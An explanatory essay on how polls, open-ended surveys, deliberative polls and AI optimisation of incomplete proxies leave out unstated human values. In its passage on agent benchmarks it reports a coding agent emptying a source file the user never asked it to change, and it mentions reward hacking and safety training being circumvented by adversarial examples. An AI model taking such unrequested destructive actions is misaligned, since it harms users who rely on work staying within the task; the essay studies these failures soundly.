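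In a 1972 lecture, "Public Opinion Does Not Exist", the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that polls rely on the false assumptions that everybody can have an opinion, that all opinions carry equal weight and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He found that French pollsters often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools, but very rarely asked whether the curriculum should change. In his view, they were asking about what worried politicians, who also paid for the polls.

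Bourdieu's title claims more than his evidence supports. Parents who are asked about politics in schools may have real opinions on it, even if they would rather talk about the curriculum. It is also hard to tell whether somebody avoided a question or nobody thought of it. His weaker point, that a poll's results partly reflect the priorities of whoever commissioned it, is much easier to accept. Even Schuman, a leading survey researcher, said something close to it. Good Authority, discussing a later book of his, quotes his warning against believing that "answers come entirely from respondents". AI companies have similar priorities too, since a firm that sells chatbot subscriptions has little reason to ask people whether they would rather use chatbots less. Training pollsters better won't close a gap that exists for this reason, but having somebody else write the questions might.

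Finally, some of those affected can't answer at all. Animals can still make choices, and in the 1970s the biologist Marian Dawkins let hens choose between a battery cage and an outdoor run as a way to gather evidence about their welfare. But she had to decide what to offer them, so the experiments could not reveal a want that neither place satisfied. People who will be born in 200 years can't make choices for us to observe. Others can speak on their behalf, but their answers are the guesses and concerns of people alive today.

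### Asking people to use their own words

If lists hide values, one remedy is to ask open questions instead. *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) offers some support for this, with an experiment which found that people's answers to open questions do, on balance, reflect the concerns that are important to them. But an open question still directs people's attention, and small changes in wording can shift that attention considerably.

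Since the 1930s, pollsters have asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country today. In 2009 hardly anyone mentioned global warming or the environment. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, tried four versions of the question on random groups of between 211 and 237 people, all of whom answered in their own words:

| Question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or environment |
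|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody acts to prevent it | 10% | 25% |

A telephone survey of about 1,000 people gave similar results, with mentions of global warming or the environment rising from 2 per cent under the first wording to 21 per cent under the last. The last wording changed the question, and its results don't mean that people would sacrifice their jobs for the climate. But a politician who took the 1 per cent as a sign of indifference would have been badly wrong. In the telephone survey, 76 per cent of people wanted the government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into problems the world will face if nothing is done.

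An open question can be narrower than a closed one. Krosnick and Presser describe an experiment in which far fewer people named crime as the country's most important problem when the question didn't include a list of answers. Respondents probably thought of crime as a local problem unless they saw it listed as a national one.

### What 1,500 people asked of AI

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyses open-ended answers from PRISM, a project in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries described how AI should behave and rated chatbot responses. Participants were asked to imagine instructing an AI language model and to describe, in two to five sentences, the traits it should consistently show and anything they didn't want to see.

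One of the researchers read every answer and coded it using a list of 51 values adapted from an existing inventory. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent. A category combining helpfulness, friendship and love had 23 per cent, usefulness and politeness had 22 per cent each, and safety from harm had 21 per cent. Only 2 per cent asked for privacy. Ten values, including democracy, forgiveness and self-respect, received no requests.

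The fact that 98 per cent of these people didn't mention privacy doesn't show that they don't care about it. The average answer was 40 words long, and the typical person completed the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. The published counts work out at fewer than three requested values per person, so if silence meant indifference, the average respondent would be indifferent to 48 of the 51 values. It is much more likely that people wrote down the first few things that came to mind, perhaps because of a recent news story or a chatbot's mistake, and then moved on.

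People also have little reason to request what they already expect to get. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think it likely that respondents left out some features because they took them for granted. This is the same problem as with boredom, though it doesn't affect every value equally. Chatbots were already polite, yet more than a fifth of respondents asked for politeness, which surprised the researchers.

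Another explanation for the zero for democracy is that the question was about an AI's character, and a person can care a great deal about living in a democracy without thinking of it as a trait for a chatbot. The wording also suggested some answers. It gave professional assistance and storytelling as examples of contexts in which an AI might behave differently, and many respondents then distinguished between the two. Some of the 12 per cent who asked for customisation may have been prompted by these examples.

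People who don't mention a value may still support or oppose it. Of 1,500 people, 131 wanted an AI to seem human, 76 didn't, 22 had mixed feelings and 1,271 said nothing on the subject. Supporters outnumbered opponents among those who gave a view, but asking everyone directly could easily change the balance.

Leaving a whole question blank is different from leaving one value out of an answer. In *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, Geer (1988) found that almost everyone in a series of American political surveys answered the open questions, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the subject rather than unable to answer. A blank may therefore indicate some indifference. But effort matters too. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* notes that people skip open questions more often than closed ones, both online and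 by phone. By contrast, someone who wrote 40 words about accuracy and none about privacy had engaged with the question.

Almost anyone would tick a box marked "truthful", but respondents who explained in open answers what they meant by truth wanted different things. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted it to rely on expert consensus or peer-reviewed science, and a few wanted facts that were unpopular or politically incorrect. An AI that satisfied one of these groups could easily annoy another.

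However, someone still has to sort the answers to an open question into categories, and the choice of categories, like a preset list, determines which values the results can contain. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale added two categories, for AI that seems human and AI that seeks a relationship with the user, because the inventory had no place for these common requests. They decided not to add categories for finer details such as brevity or style of language, so the results might not fully reflect a person who asked only for short answers in a particular style. Sorting also requires judgement. When a second person coded a tenth of the answers, the two coders agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

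Answers to open questions keep the respondent's original words, so another team can sort them again with different categories. This isn't possible with a closed question, because the data contain no record of options that weren't on the list.

Ruth could have used her 40 words to ask for flattery, if she had thought of it and been willing to admit she wanted it. One respondent came fairly close, asking AI to "validate why I may feel certain ways". The list of 51 values had no category for flattery, and the researchers discuss the respondent's request as an example of wanting AI to seem human.

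## What happens when a system optimises an incomplete list of values

Suppose a survey asks Ruth how she likes to spend her free time on Saturday. She answers "writing and exercise" and leaves out her friends because she sees them every week and takes them for granted. If a pollster publishes her answer, the report is slightly wrong but her Saturday doesn't change, whereas an AI assistant that plans her day from the answer will move time from her friends to writing and exercise. The more thoroughly the assistant optimises, the less time she will have with them.

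### The omitted-feature theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this worry into a theorem. It models the state of the world as L quantities, s = (s₁, …, s_L), all of which a person cares about. The person's true utility, U(s), rises whenever one quantity rises and the others stay the same. The quantities share limited resources, a constraint written as C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every quantity because more of anything uses more resources. Each quantity k also has a floor, b_k, below which it can't fall.

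The AI system doesn't know U. It has a proxy, a stand-in objective that rises with J of the quantities, where J is smaller than L, and ignores the rest. It keeps changing the world to push the proxy as high as possible. If this process settles at a final state s*, then:

s*_k = b_k for every quantity k that the proxy leaves out

The proof is short. If an omitted quantity were still above its floor, the system could raise the proxy by lowering that quantity a little and using the freed resources to increase a listed one, so it would not have finished optimising.

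Let Ruth's true utility be the sum of the square roots of the hours she spends writing, exercising and seeing friends, so that each extra hour of an activity adds less than the one before. The assistant's proxy counts only writing and exercise. She starts with two hours of writing, two of exercise, four with friends and one unplanned.

| Writing, exercise, friends (hours) | Proxy | True utility |
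|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 4 | 2.83 | 4.83 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

At first the assistant helps. It uses the spare hour and takes one from Ruth's time with friends, which gives her the best Saturday possible in nine hours. After that, every improvement in the proxy makes her worse off. Most of the damage comes at the end. She loses only 0.04 when her time with friends falls from three hours to two, but 0.76 when the last hour goes. The proxy rises throughout, so it doesn't show where the turning point is.

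Reaching the floor isn't always a disaster. If Ruth had started with one hour of each activity and wasted the other six, her utility would have risen from 3 to 4.24 even with no friends left in her day. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other main theorem concerns when the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. When this holds, full optimisation of any incomplete proxy drives utility down to u or lower, for any u, provided that the floor of an omitted quantity is low enough. Hours with friends stop at zero, so Ruth's loss is limited. Her savings could turn into ever larger debts, so leaving those out could cost her far more. The condition holds, for example, if the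 quantities contribute separately to both utility and cost, each has at least some minimum cost per unit, and the benefit of spending more on any one of them shrinks towards nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but give the system only the first two. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, while revenue is easy. In the paper's calculation, which uses no data from a real platform, true utility rises, levels off and then falls as the system optimises the two values it was given. The same happens with any other pair.

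Reviewers had doubts about how much the theorems prove. In the reviews NeurIPS published of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer objected that the results rely heavily on strong assumptions, and paraphrased the theorem about arbitrarily bad outcomes as close to a tautology. The assumption that everything competes for resources matters most in practice, because omitting a value is most dangerous when that value gets in the way of the listed ones. If seeing friends gave Ruth ideas for her novel, an assistant designed to help her write more would have a reason to leave her some time for them.

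### Treating the list as evidence

In the late 2010s, researchers proposed two ways for a system to work out what its instructions had left out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, a method of the same name that treats a stated objective as evidence of what the designer wants, but only in the situations the designer had in mind.

In one example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt and grass, so her objective doesn't include lava. A robot that follows the objective literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

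With inverse reward design, the robot instead asks which true objectives could have led Alice to write what she wrote. Let w̃ be the weights she gave to each kind of terrain, and w* the weights she really wants. The method assumes that she was reasonably good at choosing weights that worked on her test maps:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × average true reward, under w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces on the test maps)

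Here β is a measure of how competent the robot assumes Alice to be. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true objective:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*) × P(w*)

Suppose the robot thinks Alice may either not mind lava or consider it deadly. Both would produce identical behaviour on a map without lava, so the absence of lava from her objective leaves the robot as unsure about it as before. The robot then plans cautiously, choosing the route with the best result under the worst plausible objective, and goes around the lava.

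The researchers tested this on simulated maps that were 5 per cent lava. When the robot's sensors could identify each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. When it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava, it still did much better than a literal robot. The method did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it then had to infer Alice's wishes from behaviour planned using the classifier's labels rather than the raw readings.

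The same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. They expected the solution to depend on asking the designer follow-up questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed a version that asks the designer to compare possible objectives and selects the most informative comparisons. It substantially outperformed the original in test environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) had the designer write a separate objective for each of several environments, then combined them. Both extensions still need somebody to supply the missing information. Ruth's assistant could notice that she wrote her list with ordinary Saturdays in mind and ask before planning an unusual one, but it would have to realise that it should ask about her friends.

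### Reading values from the state of the world

The other method is to infer the missing values from what people have already done. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine that Alice sends a household robot to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the fragile vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she has been taking care not to break it.

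To do this, the robot considers every past that could have led to the room as it is now. For each possible set of values θ, it adds up the probabilities of those pasts:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over every history τ that ends in the current state s₀

The robot then looks for the values that make the current state most probable. Suppose someone who didn't care about vases would break this one on half of her trips across the room. After ten trips, the chance of finding it intact would be about one in a thousand. If she did care, the vase would almost certainly be intact. The robot adds the inferred values to its instructions, with a weight that sets the balance between the two.

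Shah and colleagues compared this method with three others in small simulated worlds:

| Test | Follow instructions literally | Avoid any change | Avoid closing off options | Infer values from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Moving toy train that the robot could break | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples to harvest, with no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
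| Train needs a battery, instructions mention it | Passes | Partly passes | Partly passes | Passes |
| Train needs a battery, instructions omit it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Vase that Alice had no reason to pass | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The one failure shows the method's main weakness. Alice's route never went near the last vase, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The robot therefore learned nothing about her preferences from the intact vase, and broke it. When the researchers made the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, and left it alone.

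This weakness matters for values that seem too obvious to mention. People want the air to contain oxygen, but Shah and colleagues point out that the oxygen is there in spite of human action, so the method would not infer that anybody wants it. Boredom might be easier to detect, since people often act to avoid repetition. It would be easier still to detect that Ruth values her friends, because her calendar shows four hours with them every Saturday. But her calendar also records hours she regrets, and the method cannot independently tell a value from a mistake.

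*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method from small grids to simulated robots with moving joints. From a single snapshot of a cheetah-like robot balancing on its front leg, the system learned to balance fairly well. Other results were mixed. When the goal was to run backwards, the system scored 5,730 from one snapshot, while a much simpler method that tried to stay similar to the snapshot scored 12,443. The researchers also had trouble training the models that simulate the past, and they assumed that one person had shaped the environment, whereas most real places reflect compromises among many people.

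*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) included the idea in a general theory in which the state of the world is one of many kinds of human feedback, alongside rewards and punishments. *AURA* (2026) applies a related approach to language-model agents, which act through software on a user's behalf. Its agent examines its surroundings to estimate what a user needs but hasn't said. On 100 test queries, the method raised the agent's score for covering such needs by 0.07, a reliable but small gain.

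### Whether language models already know

The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is connected to human values only through the proxy. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a vast amount of human writing before anyone gives it an objective. Much of that writing reflects values that no survey lists, so Ruth's assistant would probably have learned that people like to see their friends.

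Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield anticipated part of this objection in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compared an AI system's objective to a contract, which can never cover every situation. Contracts between people work anyway because shared norms and institutions help fill in what the text leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed that researchers try to build AI that could draw on the same norms and institutions. Language models may have acquired some of that ability just by learning from text.

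Tests suggest that they have it but don't use it reliably. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models 205 simulated tasks with unstated requirements. A user might ask an agent to delete old documents to free up space without saying that it should spare current projects and files with no backup. The best model met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of the tasks. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed, so this figure doesn't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested.

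More recent agents have similar problems. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 on 150 coding tasks. Each task had one automatic check for success and another for a particular kind of harm. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. One agent did this by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change. On average, the agents completed 95 per cent of the tasks, but only 37 per cent without the harm. The tasks were unusually difficult because the researchers had searched for cases in which weaker agents caused harm.

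Both studies show that an omission can still cause harm when the system has read about the missing value many times. Neither shows an agent reducing that value to its minimum, because each tests single tasks rather than long optimisation of one objective. A closer test would be to train a model to be safe, then train it only to be helpful, and see whether the safety disappears. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that the safety may persist. The same paper cites earlier work in which training on a few adversarial examples was enough to circumvent safety training, so what a model has learned about unlisted values can be fragile.

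### Stopping early and updating the list

The theorem also assumes that the system optimises as far as it can. Ruth would have been better off if her assistant had stopped at three hours of each activity, and real systems usually stop well short of the maximum. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to add some of this restraint by weakening a system's learning wherever the proxy is likely to be wrong. But designers can't tell from the proxy when the system should stop, and a nearly correct proxy offers little protection under full optimisation. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a proxy that gives even a small reward for a means to the goal leads the system to pursue the means forever and neglect the goal.

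Another remedy is to hold everything unlisted constant. If Ruth's assistant couldn't change the four hours with her friends, it would split the spare hour between writing and exercise and raise her utility to 5.16, almost the best possible. This can backfire in a changing world. One of the NeurIPS reviewers imagined a system that had to keep cutting a growing tree because the tree's height wasn't on its list.

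Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prefer that people keep revising the list. They prove that small steps will improve true utility if the list always contains the quantities that matter most at the margin and the system doesn't waste resources. For Ruth, writing and exercise matter most at the start. Once she has three hours of each activity, all three matter equally at the margin and the guarantee no longer applies. In this case, that is also the point where the assistant should stop.

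The same reviewer objected that choosing this list requires knowing the true utility function, in which case nobody would need a proxy. This is a serious problem for unasked values, because people often don't know what they have left out. They might notice a loss later and correct the list. Ruth would miss her friends within a week or two, but the user whose source file is empty may not find out for months, since the script works and the task looks finished.

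## What deliberative polls bring out and leave out

A deliberative poll gives people time to notice what they have left out before anyone acts on their answers. Fishkin designed it mainly to address a different problem, that many people answer survey questions without having an opinion.

### Opinions that did not exist before the question

Philip Converse's evidence for this came from interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 65 per cent of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Zaller and Feldman (1992) describe similar results from interviews six months apart. Only 45 to 55 per cent of people gave the same answer both times, when about 30 per cent would have done so by chance.

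These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people had an opinion. Converse's simplest model assumes that a share s of the public has a fixed view and that everyone else answers at random. If c is the rate at which random answers match by luck, the share of people who give the same answer twice is:

a = s + (1 − s)c, so s = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Converse's figures give (0.65 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 30 per cent, and Zaller and Feldman's give between 21 and 36 per cent. In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney concluded from decades of surveys that only about 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

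The model is crude. It fitted one of Converse's questions, about the government's role in housing and electric power, almost perfectly, but the others less well. Zaller and Feldman think most people have several conflicting ideas about an issue and answer from whichever comes to mind. Badly written questions could also make answers unstable. Converse replied that people who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much steadier answers to the same questions.

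The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein call values "labile" when they shift easily with how they are asked about. *Knowing What You Want* (1988) warns that when people are unsure what they want, the procedure for measuring their values can shape those values. For example, it may hint at a correct answer or suggest that people's views are clearer than they are.

Some of the best evidence comes from preference reversals. In *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic treat these as a sign that people often construct preferences while answering. Suppose Ruth can choose between a near-certain chance of winning $4 and a one-in-three chance of winning $16. Many people choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. In an experiment that Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971, 73 per cent of students priced the riskier bet higher every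 time they had chosen the safer one. Choosing and pricing ought to reveal the same preference, so at least one of these methods must also affect the answer.

If Ruth's ranking of the bets depends on how she is asked, there may be no hidden true value for a list experiment, or any other method, to uncover.

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people construct specific preferences from more basic values. Ruth may never have considered whether chatbots should praise novels, but she already enjoyed praise and respected honest critics. A good discussion would let both influence her view. If the discussion suppressed her enjoyment of praise, she could end up with a stable, well-informed opinion that left out part of what she wants.

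### Who decides what

Participants do most of the talking in a deliberative poll, but other people make most of the decisions:

| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the topic | Sponsors and organisers |
| Writing the proposals and survey questions | Organisers |
| First survey | Participants, within the options given |
| Writing the briefing | Organisers, with an advisory committee to check its balance |
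| Small-group discussion | Participants, with a moderator who follows the agenda |
| Choosing the experts | Organisers, often from the advisory committee |
| Questions to the experts | Participants |
| Final survey | Participants, within the same options as before |

Asking the same questions before and after deliberation lets organisers measure how opinions changed. But it also means a value that first comes up during the discussions can't appear in the results unless one of those questions touches on it.

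A deliberative poll's choice of topic can exclude a subject. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals taken from a Colorado law on AI. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the law covers algorithms that make decisions about people, in areas such as jobs and housing, but not generative AI. Ruth could have attended the whole event and had no reason to mention her chatbot.

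The following month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents at a forum involving Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question quite fits someone who would rather have no agents at all. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and non-profit organisations vetted the briefing, and that some of them served as experts. People in these roles can correct a one-sided briefing, but doing so does not give them a say in the choice of subject.

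The forum still produced results that a company might not have wanted. Participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks without safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. They also preferred agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing them from location or language.

### What 319 Americans thought of AI glasses

Meta and Stanford held another poll in November 2025, about glasses with a built-in AI assistant that can record what the wearer sees. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the results in June. The 319 participants, a representative sample of Americans, met in small groups by video.

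The survey asked what the glasses should record, both now and in ten years' time. It asked who should decide how people use them in public, at work or school, and in private, with options that included users, companies, governments, the AI assistant and nobody. Other questions covered whether the glasses would help people in daily life and at work, how useful they would be for learning job skills, and what personal data people would share. These are some of the largest changes, along with one smaller one:

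| Proposal | Support, before → after | Opposition, before → after | Don't know or no answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use the glasses there | 63% → 80% | 21% → 9% | 7% → 2% |
| The glasses should record only when the user tells them to | 73% → 86% | 9% → 3% | 10% → 2% |
| There should be no rules on using them in public | 36% → 24% | 48% → 65% | 8% → 0% |
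| The glasses should always be watching and decide for themselves what to record | 18% → 16% | 55% → 73% | 13% → 4% |
| Governments should decide how people use them in public | 32% → 39% | 49% → 46% | 11% → 3% |

In the last row, support for government control rose by 7 points, but the average rating barely moved. Most of the rise could have come from people who previously had no answer. The first row looks more like people changing their minds, because opposition fell by 12 points.

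A control group answered both surveys without attending the event, which should help separate the effect of deliberation from the effects of the news or of answering twice. However, the published report compares the two groups only before the event. It also shows that the share of participants who could define an AI hallucination rose from 38 to 55 per cent, while the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12 to 13 per cent.

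The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 38 to 47 per cent. It had also risen in all nine national samples at Meta's two previous forums on AI. Participants may have learned about uses that appealed to them. But Meta sells AI products, and without the control group's figures it is hard to rule out that the materials or the setting made people more favourable to AI.

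### Reasons fit for an audience

Suppose Ruth attends a deliberative poll on how chatbots should comment on people's writing. She could say "I want praise because I enjoy it", but she is more likely to say that encouragement keeps beginners writing. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, sets out the theory behind this substitution, which he associates with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In a debate about the common good, people can't argue for a policy just because it benefits them, so they have to offer reasons that others could accept. According to the theory, people who keep praising the common good eventually come to care about it, even if they were pretending at first. Elster later called this the civilizing force of hypocrisy.

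If only the first step occurs, Ruth's taste for praise is missing from the discussion but could still influence her answers to a private survey. If the second step occurs too, her preference has changed, and the final survey will accurately record the new one. Elster regards this change as a possible improvement, though a researcher compiling a list of what people want would lose her original preference.

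An audience can strongly affect how selfishly people behave. In a 1994 study by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, students could share $10 with a stranger. When not even the experimenters could tell who had given what, about two-thirds of the students kept everything, compared with about a fifth in a more conventional version. But the students were dividing money, not giving reasons, so the study supports the first step only indirectly and doesn't test the second.

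Elster also doubts that public debate removes selfish motives. There are usually several ways to promote the common good, and people can sincerely prefer the one that happens to benefit them. A publisher of self-help books might sincerely argue that chatbots that encourage their users are good for society. Debate should also have less effect on selfish motives when a question mainly concerns the speaker. Elster accepts that consumers may choose as they like between options that differ only in how they affect the consumer, and a person who says "I would like full control of my glasses" doesn't need to justify that publicly.

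### What everybody already knows

Groups also tend to discuss information that all their members already have. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three candidates for student president, one of whom had more good qualities than the others. When every member read all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. For other groups, the researchers divided some of that candidate's strengths and the rivals' weaknesses among the members. These groups still had all the information between them, but only 18 per cent chose the best candidate. A 2012 review of 65 studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups with information divided in this way, which psychologists call a hidden profile, were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members each had all the information.

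Part of the explanation is simple probability. If n people know something, and each has a probability p of mentioning it, the chance that it comes up is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each member of a group of ten has a 20 per cent chance of mentioning a point they know, a point known to everyone has an 89 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 20 per cent for a point known to one person. If three members enjoy flattery, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 49 per cent. If embarrassment halves each person's chance of mentioning it, that figure falls to 27 per cent.

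A deliberative poll gives every participant the same briefing, so the arguments in it have an advantage over any that only one or two people would think of. But the experiments behind this concern involved facts about candidates and usually had a correct answer, and people may be more eager to talk about what they want than to repeat a fact they have just read.

### Fear of disapproval

Participants may also stay silent because they expect others to think badly of them. In political settings, this expectation can lead to preference falsification. In the French constituent assembly of 1789, radical delegates insisted on voting by roll call, and lists of their opponents circulated in Paris. Many delegates spoke and voted against their convictions.

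People may hide what they think even when much less is at stake. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time. They repeated it much less often when they wrote their answers privately, which suggests that many had known the right answer but didn't want to stand out. Ruth would be confessing to vanity in front of strangers, and Stanford's researchers quote from transcripts of the discussions.

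### How well the safeguards work

Deliberative polls have safeguards against each of these problems. At the AI glasses event, software managed the speaking queue, encouraged quiet participants to talk and stepped in when people were rude. Over 90 per cent of participants agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part, although 20 per cent thought it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. A speaking queue can help Ruth get a turn, but she can still use that turn without revealing what she would rather hide.

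Confidential questionnaires offer better protection. Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to agree, and each answers the final survey alone. Ruth can argue for honest criticism all weekend and then privately choose praise, if the survey includes that option. Elster assumes that a secret ballot prevents people from voting against their real preferences. But confidentiality doesn't stop them from changing those preferences after seeing which way the majority is going, a possibility he also points out.

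A 2005 experiment in Colorado by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie shows that private opinions can move with the group. They had 63 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups with others from their own city. Afterwards, people's anonymous answers were more extreme and more alike within each group.

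Deliberative polls, which assign people to groups at random and give them balanced materials, seem to avoid most of the distortions that group discussion can produce. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn analysed 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls to check whether groups became more extreme, whether their members became more alike, and whether opinions moved towards those of socially advantaged members. None of these patterns was strong or routine. Fishkin has an obvious interest in the result, but the data cover many countries and topics. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) also found that the views of people who used AI and people who didn't generally moved closer together.

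The AI glasses poll gives no clear sign that less educated participants adopted the views of more educated ones. Average ratings differed significantly by education on one proposal before the event and on seven afterwards, although no two education levels differed significantly from each other.

This evidence is reassuring about the opinions the surveys measure, but it can't show whether participants kept quiet about something the surveys didn't cover. If Ruth and two others in her group all hid that they like praise, the group's opinions on the listed proposals might still show no sign of a problem.

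Participants can raise new subjects through their questions to the experts. Each small group drafts its own questions, so somebody could ask whether chatbots that flatter people make them happier. But the group has to choose that question over others, and an expert answers it. The published percentages will not show that anybody cared about the subject, so readers will learn of it only if organisers also analyse the questions.

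### Discovering a value that nobody foresaw

A deliberative poll can produce a surprising result without revealing an unforeseen value. In 2005 the Chinese township of Zeguo asked a random sample of residents to choose among 30 possible public projects, and sewage treatment did better than officials had expected. The poll revealed how much residents wanted sewage treatment, but that option was already on the list.

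In a clear case of deliberation bringing out a value, neither the first survey nor the briefing would mention it, and participants in several groups would raise it without prompting. Organisers would then need to ask the whole sample about it in private, because a few eloquent speakers could make a rare concern seem common.

In the AI glasses poll, almost three-quarters of participants ended up opposing glasses that are always watching, and the survey question allowed for no exceptions. But the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found two points in the discussions that a company would miss if it read only the percentages. Participants supported constant processing for people with disabilities, who might otherwise have to keep giving permission for help with seeing or hearing, and some worried that the glasses would weaken people's critical thinking.

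But the briefing described uses for the glasses, so the organisers may have suggested accessibility themselves, and the report doesn't give the number of participants who agreed with either point. No well-known deliberative poll clearly meets all the conditions. The design may be more responsible for this than the participants, since a final survey that repeats the first has no place for a new value. Organisers could fix this with little extra work by reading the transcripts before the final survey and adding questions about whatever came up. Ruth could then privately answer a question about praise, as long as somebody in one of the groups had been willing to mention it aloud.

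## What collective constitution exercises bring out and leave out

Participants in a collective constitution exercise can add any value they notice is missing, because they write the options themselves. In a deliberative poll, the organisers write the options in advance. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the first such constitution exercise in 2023 and documented it thoroughly enough that readers can trace a statement from the participant who wrote it to the trained model and see where it might get lost.

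### Recruitment and the opening question

The 1,002 participants roughly matched the American adult population in age, gender, income and geography, but each had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read a news article about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues added this screening test because people in their pilots had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. They assumed it wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But people can have heard of ChatGPT without having recently discussed generative AI or read about it. A call-centre worker who had never followed the subject couldn't take part, even if AI was about to change her job.

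Participants saw the heading "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and a short explanation that the researchers wanted the chatbot to reflect the public's values. The researchers presented the chatbot as a given and asked for rules, which apply to everybody. Ruth might want praise for her own chapters without believing that every chatbot should praise every writer, so she might not think to propose it as a rule.

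To show what a rule could look like, the organisers supplied 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, because participants' statements soon outnumbered them. However, nine of the 21 appear recognisably in the final constitution, including rules against using threatening language and endorsing torture. Those nine may be there only because hardly anyone objects to them. The organisers had labelled eight seeds potentially controversial, on subjects such as free speech, marginalised communities and support for democracy. Only one of the eight, about conspiracy theories, has a counterpart in the final text.

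### From 1,127 statements to 275

Participants could choose to add their own statements only after voting on at least 30. They still submitted 1,127. The Collective Intelligence Project, which moderated the exercise alone, reduced these to 275. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible, and those about a product's capabilities rather than values.

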